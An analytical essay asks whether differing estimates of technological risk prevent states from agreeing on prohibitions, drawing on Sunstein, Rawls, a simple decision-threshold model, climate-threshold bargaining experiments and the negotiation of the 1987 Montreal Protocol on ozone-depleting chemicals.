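# Whether disagreement about technological risk prevents agreement on shared prohibitions

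## The question and the concepts it needs

A prohibition, or red line, is a rule that forbids a use, a behaviour or a development whatever its benefits in a particular case. Governments have negotiated over such rules for ozone-depleting chemicals, human cloning and autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets from sensor data without further human action. Scientists, politicians and campaigners now propose them for advanced AI. Often, some of the people negotiating have expected serious harm while others have thought it remote or unproven.

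People draw two opposite conclusions from this. Some conclude that states will not accept a burdensome ban until they agree about the danger. The burdens begin the day the ban takes effect, while the harm it averts is only a possibility, and a government that doubts that possibility has little reason to accept the burdens. Others think states can agree on what to forbid without agreeing why. They consider it a mistake to delay negotiations until the experts settle their dispute, since the dispute may never end and the rule may not depend on it.

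In international relations theory, *A theory of international technology regulation* (2025) makes a claim close to the first. It traces the failure of cooperation over new technologies to uncertainty and to states' unequal material capacities. Together these create a severe collective action problem, in which all states would gain from joint restraint but each has reason to leave the restraint to others. On this account, states cannot reach robust agreements about a technology while it is young. The problem eases with time, but by then the technology is embedded in industries and institutions, and states have less capacity and incentive to depart from existing rules. The rules therefore harden without changing much in substance. The article illustrates the argument with nuclear power and synthetic biology.

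The theory supports the first claim less than it may seem to, because it attributes failure to uncertainty, which all the parties may share. States with identical views of the danger could therefore fail in the way it describes. The second half of the theory is also a problem for anyone who takes the first claim as advice, because a government that waits for evidence may find that the technology is too entrenched to restrict by the time the evidence comes.

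The second claim comes from law and political philosophy. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein opened his lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* with John Stuart Mill's observation that people who "differ in their ultimate standard" often agree on secondary ends. Some theorists go further and argue that parties find a fair rule easier to accept behind a "veil of uncertainty", where they cannot tell whether the rule will help or hurt them.

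### What the parties may disagree about

Both claims use the word "disagreement" loosely, and a good deal depends on what it covers.

Uncertainty means not knowing whether, when or how badly a technology will do harm. Policy scholars often make finer distinctions. Yarnold, Maher and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty*, a handbook chapter on emerging technologies, reserve "risk" for situations where people can list the possible events and give each a plausible probability. They use "uncertainty" where people know the possible outcomes but lack the information for objective probabilities, and "ignorance" where nobody can even list the outcomes. They argue that the environmental effects of new technologies often fall under ignorance. Any probability a government gives for a technological catastrophe is therefore likely to be a judgement rather than an estimate based on many past cases.

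A risk disagreement is a difference between the parties' estimates of the probability or size of a harm. Two governments that both put the chance of disaster at 10% are uncertain but have no risk disagreement. If one instead put it at 1% and the other at 99%, they would disagree about as much as possible, though each would be nearly certain.

Parties with the same estimate of a risk can still disagree about a ban. They may have different values, and so disagree about how bad the harm would be, how much people not yet born should count, or whether an act is wrong whatever its consequences. Their interests may conflict, for example if the ban would close an industry in one country but not in another. Or each may be willing to comply if the others do, but doubt that they will.

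These obstacles are easy to confuse, because people can argue for nearly any position in the language of risk. Yarnold and colleagues point out that assessors make value judgements before they analyse anything, when they choose which impacts to count, what level of risk to tolerate and what standard of proof to demand. Two agencies can reach opposite verdicts from the same data, which will look to an outsider like a scientific dispute. People can also present their own interests as concerns about risk. Sunstein (2003) observed in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that European farmers invoke precaution to stifle American competitors, who are far more likely to grow genetically modified crops.

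Asking what would end a dispute is a rough test of its cause. Better evidence should narrow a disagreement about risk, even if slowly, but will do little to resolve a difference of values. Compensation can settle a conflict of interests. Verification, which means checking that other parties keep a rule, can reduce distrust. If a government gets the evidence it asked for and still refuses a prohibition, its estimate of the risk was probably not the reason.

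### Agreement without shared reasons

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, Sunstein (1995) uses the title phrase for agreement on a rule or result among people who do not agree on the reasons for it. He drew the idea from legal controversies. The participants agree on an outcome and a fairly narrow explanation of it, without trying to agree on anything more general. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Sunstein regarded this as an important source of social stability and a way for people with different convictions to show each other respect.

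Suppose the owners of the flats in a building vote to ban charcoal grills on the balconies. One owner is afraid of fire. Her neighbour thinks the fire risk is negligible but cannot stand the smoke. A third cares about neither and wants to keep the insurance premium down. All three support the same rule for different reasons, and nobody had to settle the first two owners' disagreement about the fire risk before the vote.

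Suppose somebody then buys an electric grill. The owner who feared fire is content because it has no coals, her neighbour objects because it still smokes, and the third owner wants to know what the insurer thinks. The word "charcoal" does not settle the dispute, so they now have to argue about their reasons for the rule, which they had skipped. Such agreements have a known weakness in that they hold for the cases people had in mind, but can break at the first case where the reasons lead to different answers. This weakness matters more for technology than for balconies, because new cases keep arriving and each one can reopen the scope of the rule, meaning which acts, systems or uses it covers.

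In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) described agreements on abstract formulas, such as freedom of speech, alongside agreements on particular doctrines and practices. The abstract formulas help people write a constitution, and the particular agreements help them live under it. If the owners had agreed only that nobody may use a balcony dangerously, they would have started arguing about fire when someone first brought out a charcoal grill. Treaty negotiators also have to choose between general and precise wording. General wording probably attracts more signatures, but the governments that sign do not yet know what they have agreed to. Precise wording makes their commitments clear but is more likely to go out of date.

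The philosopher John Rawls used the term overlapping consensus for agreement on principles that people with different moral outlooks each endorse for their own reasons. In *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus* (1987), he asked how a democracy could remain stable over generations when its citizens hold opposed religious and philosophical doctrines and the state does not force one doctrine on them all. He noted that different premises may lead to the same conclusion, so citizens could reach the same principles of justice from different starting points. His model case contains three views. A religious believer accepts the principles because her account of faith leads to toleration. A follower of Kant or Mill derives them from a liberal moral philosophy. A third citizen has no complete doctrine to derive them from but finds the political values weighty enough by themselves.

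Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a *modus vivendi*, an arrangement that lasts only as long as it suits everyone. His typical example is a treaty between two states whose aims conflict. Each keeps the treaty because neither gains by breaking it, and each is ready to pursue its goals at the other's expense if conditions change. Toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century would have been a modus vivendi, since both faiths held that a ruler must uphold the true religion and repress heresy. Whichever side became dominant would have ended it. In an overlapping consensus, each group supports the principle on its merits and would continue to support it after winning power.

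By that test, many prohibitions between states are likely to start as a modus vivendi. Rawls thought such an arrangement could become more than that. He argued that most people's doctrines are loose, and that most citizens accept common principles without working out how these follow from their other beliefs. They come to value what the principles achieve, and if they later notice a conflict between the principles and their doctrine, they may well revise the doctrine. This took generations with religious toleration. Whether governments do anything similar with a ban on a technology is an open question, because Rawls framed the idea for the institutions of a constitutional democracy and left extending it to relations between states for later.

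An overlapping consensus can also fail when a new case makes the parties' reasons matter. Rawls conceded that if someone insists a question is important enough to justify civil strife, the others may have to assert parts of their own doctrine they had hoped to leave out. He also called agreement on principles "worthless" without agreed rules for assessing evidence when applying those principles. He based those rules on common sense and on the methods and conclusions of science where these are not controversial. The science is usually controversial in a dispute about technological catastrophe, so the parties lack that common ground when they have to decide a hard case.

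The lawyers in Sunstein's theory and the citizens in Rawls's disagree mainly about principles. Both theories give good reason to think that people with different values can still agree on a common rule. We need a separate argument to establish whether the same is true of people who estimate a probability differently.

### The precautionary principle

Diplomats already have a standard response to scientific doubt. The precautionary principle holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious harm. Its best-known wording is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, from the 1992 United Nations conference, under which states are not to use such uncertainty as a reason to delay cost-effective measures to protect the environment from "threats of serious or irreversible damage".

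The precautionary approach in Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration is milder than its reputation. It bars states from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone measures against environmental damage where the threat is serious or irreversible. However, it covers only cost-effective measures, states are to apply it "according to their capabilities", and it sets no probability at which they must act.

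Sunstein's 2003 article quotes two stronger versions. Under the World Charter for Nature of 1982, activities should not proceed when people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects. In the Wingspread Declaration of 1998, a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists placed the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity. Yarnold and colleagues report that supporters of the strong form argue that whoever introduces a technology tends to have more power than its opponents, as when a multinational seed company faces local farmers, and should therefore carry the burden.

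Sunstein made a lasting objection to the strong form of the principle, which is that every option carries risks, including doing nothing. A new crop, for example, might damage ecosystems but might also prevent hunger. The principle would require regulators to ban the crop because of the first risk and to allow it because of the second. Taken literally, it forbids action, inaction and everything in between. Sunstein thought it seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks: they feel losses more keenly than gains of the same size, assume that nature is benign, and focus on whichever hazard comes easily to mind.

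The objection seems right about the strong versions but has little force against the Rio wording, which does not forbid anything. Sunstein himself granted that even a low risk may justify regulation, and compared this to the large sums governments spend to guard against a small chance of terrorist attack. The principle does not specify how low a risk is still enough. It is also little use between parties who already disagree. It was meant for governments that share an uncertainty and are tempted to wait. If one government sees a serious threat and another sees none, they will disagree about whether Principle 15 applies.

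### A model of the decision threshold

Simple arithmetic gives the missing number. Let *p* be the probability a party assigns to the technology causing a catastrophe, and *L* the loss if it does. Let *r* be the share of the risk that the ban would remove, which is rarely all of it. Let *c* be what the party gives up by accepting the ban, in the same units as *L*.

Without the ban the party expects to lose *p* × *L*. With the ban it expects to lose (1 − *r*) × *p* × *L* from the risk that remains, plus the cost *c*. The ban is the better choice when the second sum is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

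*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*.

Dividing both sides by *r* × *L* gives the decision threshold, the lowest probability of catastrophe at which a party finds the prohibition worth its cost:

*p*\* = *c* / (*r* × *L*).

Strictly, at exactly *p*\* the party is indifferent, and above it the party supports the ban.

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000 units and a ban would remove half the risk, so that *r* × *L* is 500. One party puts the probability of catastrophe at 1% and another at 20%. These figures are invented, though experts' estimates of extinction risk from AI lie at least as far apart. If each party gives up 2 units under the ban, the threshold is 2/500, or 0.4%, and both estimates are above it. By its own estimate, the sceptical party would prevent an expected loss of 5 units and the worried party 100. Both amounts exceed 2, so both parties accept the ban even though their estimates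 differ by a factor of twenty.

If the cost of the ban rises to 50 units, the threshold becomes 10%, which lies between the two estimates, so one party accepts the ban and the other refuses. If the cost rises to 150, the threshold is 30% and both refuse, so their disagreement again has no effect on the outcome. For this pair, disagreement about the risk affects the outcome only when the ban costs between 5 and 100 units.

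| Cost of the ban (*c*) | Share of risk removed (*r*) | Decision threshold | Party at 1% | Party at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4% | accepts | accepts |
| 50 | 0.5 | 10% | refuses | accepts |
| 150 | 0.5 | 30% | refuses | refuses |
| 2 | 0.1 | 2% | refuses | accepts |

So the first of the two opposing claims is too strong as it stands. Disagreement about the danger blocks a ban only when the estimates lie on both sides of the threshold. The word "costly" in that claim carries most of the weight, since a high cost lifts the threshold into the range where estimates differ. (The threshold need not be the same for everyone, and where it differs, each party has to clear its own.)

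The last row of the table shows the effect of distrust. Here the parties expect so much cheating that the ban would remove only a tenth of the risk. The cost is still 2, but the threshold rises from 0.4% to 2%, so the sceptical party no longer accepts the ban. It would accept with the same estimate if it trusted the others to comply, but an observer who saw it refuse a low-cost ban might well blame its scepticism. Distrust may also raise *c*, because a state that keeps the rule while a rival breaks it can fall behind as well as lose money.

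Values and interests affect the decision through the other variables. Two governments may both put *p* at 1%, *r* at 0.5 and the ban's cost at 2. If one counts the loss as 1,000 and the other, which gives little weight to future generations, counts it as 100, their thresholds are 0.4% and 4%, so only the first will accept the ban even though they agree on *p*. Similarly, if both put *p* at 5% but the ban costs one government 2 units and the other 50, only the first will accept it.

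Sunstein's objection is that a ban may create dangers of its own, and these can be counted in *c*. If the cheap ban in the example also brought a 1% chance of an equally large loss by some other route, its cost would rise from 2 to 12 and its threshold to 2.4%. This removes the paralysis, because the party now compares the two dangers. But the parties can also disagree about the probability of the danger the ban creates.

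This matters most for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A party may set *L* so high for such a risk that the threshold falls almost to zero. With *L* at a million, *r* at 0.5 and *c* at 50, the threshold is 0.01%, and nearly anyone who takes the danger seriously at all should support the ban. But a large *L* also gives more weight to the ban's own dangers. If the ban could itself cause a loss on that scale, its ordinary costs hardly matter, and the question becomes whether *p* × *r* is larger than the probability that the ban causes such a loss.

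Agreement probably becomes harder over time in one respect. *A theory of international technology regulation* does not use this model, but its account of lock-in suggests that *c* grows as industries come to depend on a technology. Meanwhile, evidence may bring the parties' estimates of the danger closer together. Parties who could have agreed when the cost was 2, despite very different estimates, may later face a cost of 50 even though their estimates are much closer.

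### What the model leaves out

Some reasons for or against a ban do not depend on *p*. A person who believes that a machine should never decide to kill a human being will want to forbid it even if the machine never errs, and someone who thinks the state should not forbid research may oppose a ban at any probability. Such people have no threshold to calculate, and new evidence about the risk gives them no reason to change their position.

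The model also treats the ban as an offer that each party takes or leaves, whereas real parties bargain. In the earlier example, the ban costs each side 50. The worried party values it at 100 and gains 50, while the sceptical party values it at 5 and loses 45. If the worried party pays the other 47, both gain by their own estimates, and neither has to change its mind about the danger. Bargaining can also make agreement harder. A party well above its threshold may hold out for better terms, and may understate its estimate of the danger to be paid for a concession it would have made for nothing.

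Finally, a state does not have a single *p*. Its defence ministry, environment ministry, largest companies and legislature may each have their own estimate, and a ban would burden some of them more than others. A firm that would lose its main product can block a treaty that would benefit the country. A government may also sign to protect its standing or its alliances, which have little to do with the technology. The probability that a delegation states in a negotiation is therefore weak evidence of why its government acts, and it is worth checking against what the government does when the burden of the ban or the means of verifying it changes.

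## Bargaining experiments and models of agreement under uncertainty

When real negotiations over a danger fail, it is hard to tell whether uncertainty was responsible, because commercial interests, alliances and domestic politics also affect the talks. A laboratory game can vary the uncertainty while holding everything else fixed. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, ran such a game with 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, who played in groups of ten for real money. Climate change motivated the research, but the instructions never mentioned it.

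### The game

Each player received €11 to spend and another €20 that could only cover losses. With the €11, a player could buy poker chips for a common pot, up to ten cheap ones at €0.10 each and up to ten expensive ones at €1 each. The cheap chips stood for ordinary cuts in emissions and the expensive ones for removing carbon dioxide from the air. Every chip in the pot paid each of the ten players €0.05. If the pot held too few chips at the end, every player lost a much larger sum.

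The tipping point is the number of chips needed to avoid that loss. Barrett and Dannenberg call it the threshold, but it differs from the decision threshold, which is a probability.

Before buying any chips, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips. Everyone saw all the proposals and pledges, but none were binding. The players then bought their chips at the same time, each identified only by a letter.

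Ten groups played each of four versions. One version had no uncertainty, one had an uncertain loss, one had an uncertain tipping point, and one had both. After the players had bought their chips, a computerised wheel drew the uncertain values, with every value in the range equally likely.

| Loss per player | Tipping point (chips) | Mean chips bought by a group | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
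| €15 | 150 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| €10 to €20 | 150 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| €15 | 100 to 200 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| €10 to €20 | 100 to 200 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

The two failures in the first version each happened because a single player bought far fewer chips than pledged. When the tipping point was uncertain, sixteen of the twenty groups bought too few chips to have any chance of succeeding. The other four had chances of between 7% and 20%, and all of them failed when the wheel was spun.

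### Why the location of the danger matters more than its size

An expensive chip costs €1 and returns €0.05 to the buyer and €0.50 to the whole group, so the only reason to buy one is to avoid the large loss.

Suppose the tipping point is 150 chips and nine players have each bought 15, ten cheap and five expensive, for a total of 135. The tenth player can buy her 15 chips for €6 or buy none. Buying none saves her €6 but forfeits the €0.75 her own chips would have returned to her, a net gain of €5.25. But the group then misses the tipping point, and she loses €15. It is therefore in her own interest to buy the chips, and the other nine players are in the same position.

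A player would not contribute if she expected the others to hold back, because her 20 chips could not reach 150 alone. Game theorists call this a coordination game because each player wants to contribute if the others will. Pledges work well here because nobody gains by breaking one. Barrett applies the same logic to states in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, where he writes that "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe".

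If the loss is uncertain, somewhere between €10 and €20, the tenth player still saves only €5.25 by giving nothing. Even the smallest possible loss is nearly twice that, so she can tell that the loss would outweigh her saving without knowing its exact size.

If the tipping point is uncertain and could lie anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip beyond the hundredth lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to a buyer who stands to lose €15, so with the usual €0.05 she gets €0.20 for her €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the ten players together, so the group would do best to buy all 200.

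But if everyone else intends to buy 20 chips, a player who buys only her ten cheap ones saves €10. She gives up €0.50 in payments and accepts a 10% chance of losing €15, an average loss of €1.50, so she comes out €8 ahead. If all ten players reason this way, the pot stops at 100 chips and the loss is certain, so even the cheap chips look like a waste. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by holding back, although all would gain if nobody did.

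Players gave more than the theory's prediction of zero. About a third gave nothing, but a slightly larger share gave exactly ten chips, which was all of their cheap ones. When only the tipping point was uncertain, players pledged an average of 15.8 chips, slightly more than the 14.7 pledged under no uncertainty, but 82% then gave less than they had pledged. When the tipping point was known, 98% gave at least as much as they had pledged.

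A questionnaire afterwards suggests that the players had not simply misread the odds. Their average guesses about the tipping point were close to the middle of the range, and cautious players behaved much like bold ones. So cooperation collapsed among people who had the same information and, as far as anyone could tell, did not really disagree about the risk. It collapsed because each player wanted the others to pay, a temptation that a known tipping point had kept in check.

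### How far the uncertainty must narrow

Better science might then restore cooperation by narrowing the range of possible tipping points, and the same arithmetic gives an estimate of how narrow the range must be. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the possible tipping points span *w* chips, that chip reduces her expected loss by €15/*w*, so she gains by buying it only if *w* is no more than 15/0.95, or about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, compared groups facing ranges above and below this threshold, keeping the average tipping point at 150.

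| Possible tipping points | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Players who gave at least what they pledged | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | decisive | 98% | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 80% | 4 of 10 with certainty; the rest had a chance of at least 30% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 55% | none |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 46% | none |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 18% | none with certainty; one had a 7% chance |

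Narrowing the range of uncertainty from 100 chips to 20 did not save any groups. On this evidence, a government that funds research in the hope of an agreement may see no benefit until the research is nearly finished.

The formula also implies that players facing a bigger loss will cooperate under a wider range of uncertainty, though neither experiment tested this. With a loss of €95, it predicts that players would cooperate even if the tipping point could lie anywhere between 100 and 200. The loss from an existential risk would be enormous, so an unknown danger point, such as the one people fear in AI development, might be less of an obstacle to cooperation than the climate game suggests, but only if all parties believed the loss was that large.

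Real governments also meet repeatedly and learn as they go, while these players acted only once. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had groups of six play ten rounds, with $40 per player. Some groups had to contribute $120 in total, and others an unknown sum between $0 and $240. If a group fell short, each player lost 90% of their remaining money. After round five, some groups unexpectedly received a warning that narrowed the range to $84–156 or to $108–132.

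The wide warning had no reliable effect. Groups given the narrow warning contributed $124 on average, compared with $101 in groups given no warning. With a tipping point of $120, 70% of the narrowly warned groups would have avoided the loss, compared with 30% of the unwarned groups, but with ten groups in each condition this difference was not statistically significant. Only two of the ten narrowly warned groups contributed the $132 that would have guaranteed they avoided the loss, although this required just $22 from each player.

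Hurlstone and colleagues conclude, as the earlier experiments did, that uncertainty undermines cooperation. But their unwarned groups did better than that suggests. The best joint contribution was about $107, because insuring against every possible tipping point up to $240 would have taken all the players' money. They gave $101, when pure self-interest would have produced about $11. They failed often mainly because full protection was too expensive, and much less because of free riding. The range in this game started at zero, so even the first dollar reduced the risk slightly, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg's players got no protection from their first hundred chips. That design probably contributed to the collapse in the Magdeburg game.

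All these players knew the odds. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2015) also ran games in which players did not know how likely each tipping point was. Every group succeeded when it knew the tipping point. Uncertainty generally reduced success, and reduced it most when the probabilities were also unknown, as they usually are for new technologies.

### Models in which uncertainty helps

Other work reaches the opposite conclusion. In 1985, the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan developed the idea of the veil of uncertainty for constitutional rules. They argued that when people don't know what position they will occupy, each has reason to prefer a rule that is tolerable from any position. The political scientist Oran Young applied the idea to environmental treaties. If he is right, governments should find it easier to limit a technology before they know which of them will lead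 in it.

Kolstad (2005), in *Piercing the Veil of Uncertainty in Transboundary Pollution Agreements*, modeled two countries that share a pollution problem and do not yet know how much they would each benefit from a clean-up. He measured the difficulty of agreement by the payment a reluctant country would need to accept the plan that is best for the two together. On average, this payment is larger after the countries learn their benefits than before.

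An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose each unit of clean-up, by either country, is worth between 0 and 1 to each of them. Each country's cost is half the square of the number of units it cleans up. Before they learn the true values, both expect 0.5. Under the best joint plan, each cleans up one unit, which raises each country's expected payoff from 0.375 if they act separately to 0.5, so both accept without any payment. Suppose instead they first discover that the true values are 0.2 for the first country and 0.8 for the second. The joint plan is the same, but it lowers the first country's payoff from 0.18 to -0.10 and raises the second's from 0.48 to 1.10. The first country will refuse unless the second pays it at least 0.28.

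The veil works in this example by hiding which country would benefit, and so hiding a conflict of interests. Barrett and Dannenberg's ten players were uncertain about a danger that would hit them all equally, and their stakes were identical, so the chip game had no such conflict to hide. Kolstad's two countries also cannot free ride on an agreement among others, because there is no agreement if either refuses. The veil also has to cover the important differences between the countries. If one can clean up at less than half the other's cost, the joint plan gives it so much of the work that it may demand payment even before anyone knows the benefits.

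Kolstad got a less encouraging result when he modeled many countries. In *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Kolstad 2003), countries choose whether to join a treaty or stay outside and benefit from it anyway. Uncertainty by itself reduces the number that join, while learning can raise or lower it. The paper also cites economist Richard Cooper's study of a century or more of public health agreements, which concluded that countries rarely cooperate while the benefits remain uncertain. Cooper attributed this to governments' diverse views about which actions led to which outcomes. His explanation is much closer to disagreement about risk than anything in the chip game, and it counts against the veil of uncertainty argument.

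Uncertainty can also raise the number of countries that join a treaty while lowering how much they do, or the reverse. Boucher and Bramoullé (2010), in *Providing Global Public Goods under Uncertainty*, model identical countries that dislike risk. In their model, a treaty settles at roughly the smallest group that benefits from acting together. Each member stays because the others would stop acting if it left, which makes it decisive in much the same way as the tenth player when the tipping point is known.

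When a treaty funds research that might fail, members stand to lose more the more they spend, so uncertainty makes them spend less. A larger group is then needed to make the project worthwhile, and participation tends to rise as ambition falls. When a treaty limits pollution, the result tends to reverse. Countries outside the treaty continue to pollute, and members can reduce the resulting risk only by cutting their own emissions further. A group of any given size therefore cuts more, so a smaller group is enough and participation tends to fall.

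A prohibition looks more like the pollution treaty, since its members give up an activity but outsiders can still create the same dangers. If so, the model predicts that uncertainty will produce a strict ban with few members, rather than the broad, weak agreement it predicts for joint research. This prediction depends heavily on the assumption that governments dislike risk. If governments are risk-neutral, the model gives the same result for pollution treaties and joint research.

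### Governments and uncertain climate science

*The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus* (Hai, 2025) examines negotiations between actual governments. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) summarises climate research for policymakers, and its member governments must approve each summary line by line. Hai took 574 statements from six of these summaries, negotiated between 2013 and 2023, and recorded which of 86 countries backed or opposed each other over the wording. The IPCC attaches a level of confidence to almost every statement, so Hai could compare disputes over firm findings with disputes over tentative ones.

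Hai found that the main division was between large polluters on opposite sides of world politics, such as the United States and India. These countries clashed less over uncertain statements than over certain ones, contrary to the usual expectation that doubt gives parties more to argue about. Hai's explanation is that they share an interest in keeping the overall burden light. They can agree to stress the doubt when a finding is weak, but when it is firm, they are left to argue over which of them should bear the burden.

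The effect is small. The United States and Saudi Arabia disagreed on 22 of the statements and agreed on 14. For a pair this far apart, the most uncertain science would mean about two fewer disagreements, though Hai calls this estimate noisy. He had also expected uncertainty to increase disagreement between heavy polluters and countries with low emissions, but the data did not show this.

The governments agreed on wording that weakened the case for action, so their agreement should not be read as good news for treaties. *Scientific Consensus and International Climate Cooperation* (Hai 2021), an early draft, reported that pairs of countries that compromised over science were more likely to agree in later policy talks, though the effect faded. The 2025 article is more careful and argues that agreement on weak science may lead to a weak agreement or to none. Hai's example is the Paris Agreement,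 which has broad membership and voluntary commitments. His evidence is also a reason to be wary of what governments say about risk, since their readings of the science tend to follow their bargaining positions.

### When the estimates conflict

None of this settles whether disagreement about risk blocks a prohibition. The experiments used small sums and mostly students, as did all but one of the twenty related studies that Barrett and Dannenberg list. No player had an industry to protect or voters to answer to. The states in the models are just as simplified, and often identical. Most importantly, nearly everyone in this work shares the same uncertainty. The players were told the same range and the same odds, whereas governments arguing about a ban may hold conflicting estimates.

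Barrett and Dannenberg did not test conflicting risk estimates, but their chip game allows a rough guess at the effect. Suppose the tipping point is known to be 150 chips, but some players doubt that missing it will cost them €15. A player saves €5.25 by giving nothing, so she will still buy her 15 chips if she puts the chance of the loss at 35% or more. Players who put it at 40% and at 100% would therefore behave identically as long as all ten contribute. A player at 20% would drop out. Eight players could make up for two like her, but if they shared equally, each would have to buy about 19 chips, at a net cost of about €9. That is worth paying only for someone who puts the chance of the loss at roughly 60% or more, so a player at 40% would refuse. If three dropped out, the remaining seven could buy only 140 chips.

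An older model from economic policy does include genuine disagreement. In *International Macroeconomic Policy Coordination When Policymakers Do Not Agree*, Frankel and Rockett (1988) modelled negotiations between two governments that held different beliefs about how the world economy works. The governments could generally still find a package that both expected to benefit from, because each judged it by its own theory. But the package could then move the economy in the wrong direction. In the working paper, Frankel and Rockett (1986) tried 512 combinations of American beliefs, foreign beliefs and true models, with the governments coordinating both monetary and fiscal policy. The bargain made the United States better off in 183 cases and worse off in 228.

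## Ozone-depleting chemicals, restricted while the science was disputed

In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty limiting chemicals they suspected, but could not prove, were destroying the ozone layer. Unlike the players in the chip game, these governments had industries to protect, and had spent months arguing over how strict the limits should be.

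The chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and the related halons. Manufacturers used them in spray cans, refrigerators, foam, electronics and fire protection because they were stable, non-toxic and fairly cheap. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that few gamblers would have bet on the talks succeeding.

### From hypothesis to treaty

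In 1973, Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, who were studying rocket emissions, theorised that chlorine in the stratosphere could destroy ozone in a chain reaction lasting decades. This did not seem urgent, because scientists thought the stratosphere contained very little chlorine. A year later, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland identified CFCs as a source. CFCs do not break down in the lower atmosphere, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where radiation splits them and frees their chlorine. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer, so losing it would mean more cases.

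Many scientists and companies attacked the hypothesis. Industry and its allies in government also argued that alternatives to CFCs did not exist, cost too much or would not work. The American public reacted sooner than most governments. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2008) reports that consumers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1977, Congress allowed regulators to act, without first proving harm, against any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the stratosphere and endanger health. The United States banned CFCs in non-essential aerosols the following year.

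The first treaty, *The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, set no limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. Governments adopted it in March 1985. It obliged its members to take "appropriate measures" against activities likely to modify the ozone layer, which in practice meant research, monitoring and cooperation. The same day, governments also adopted a resolution urging states to control their CFC emissions as far as practicable until a stricter protocol existed.

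Two months later, British scientists published measurements from Halley Bay in Antarctica showing that ozone there in early spring was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. No model had predicted such a drop, and the scientists had hesitated to publish because the figures seemed hard to believe. American and Japanese satellites had missed it because their computers rejected readings so far below the expected range.

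Formal negotiations on limits began in late 1986. The United States proposed cutting CFCs by 95%, and the European Community proposed a freeze. They settled on a 50% cut.

### What the signatories knew

When governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, they had no direct evidence that CFCs had thinned the ozone layer over populated regions. Benedick recalls that thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically significant loss over the middle latitudes. Models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years at existing emissions, and their forecasts changed with each refinement, sometimes contradicting earlier ones. The available measurements showed less ultraviolet light reaching the ground, not more. An ozone hole had appeared over Antarctica, but most scientists considered it an anomaly that might have natural causes.

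The chemical theory was better supported. Benedick told the American Physical Society in 2001 that it was "robust", and that negotiators had a clear idea of what serious ozone loss would do. This seems to conflict with his Senate testimony, in which he called the theories speculative and unproven. The two accounts are compatible if negotiators broadly accepted that CFCs could destroy ozone and that the results would be grave, but did not know whether ozone loss had already begun or how fast it would happen.

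They also had access to much of the same science. About 150 scientists of various nationalities had produced a joint assessment, *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, and in 1987 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) held a meeting to compare the models' forecasts under different controls. Benedick considers this common body of data a prerequisite for agreement. It probably narrowed the disagreement about risk but left a great deal of uncertainty.

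Much of American industry was willing to accept limits on CFCs even though it did not regard their danger as proven. The Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a coalition of about 500 American producers and users, accepted international controls in September 1986. Yet in 1987 the leading producer, DuPont, told Congress that there was no imminent crisis and that the science was inconclusive, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*.

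The evidence arrived soon after the treaty. About two weeks after the signing, an expedition to Antarctica reported high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal drop in ozone yet. In March 1988, an international panel confirmed that CFCs and halons were responsible for the ozone hole. It also found small but significant ozone losses over the northern hemisphere between 1969 and 1986. The models that informed the treaty had underestimated the danger.

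Scientists later worked out that chlorine over Antarctica had tripled from its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion with no visible effect, and that ozone collapsed once chlorine passed about 2 parts per billion. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, players failed to cooperate when they knew there was a tipping point but not where it was. The Montreal negotiators also faced a tipping point, but they did not know it existed because their models did not show one, so they could treat each cut as reducing the harm.

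### The terms of the 1987 treaty

The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, as printed by the UK Foreign Office in 1990, covered five CFCs and three halons but did not ban their production or use.

| Starting date | Limit on a country's annual consumption |
|---|---|
| July 1989 | CFCs: no more than in 1986 |
| January 1992 | Halons: no more than in 1986 |
| July 1993 | CFCs: 80% of the 1986 level |
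| July 1998 | CFCs: 50% of the 1986 level, unless the parties vote otherwise |

Consumption meant production plus imports minus exports. The limits applied to all the CFCs together, weighted by how much ozone each was estimated to destroy, so a country could start by cutting whichever was easiest to replace. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay each step by ten years. Another clause made an allowance for factories already under construction.

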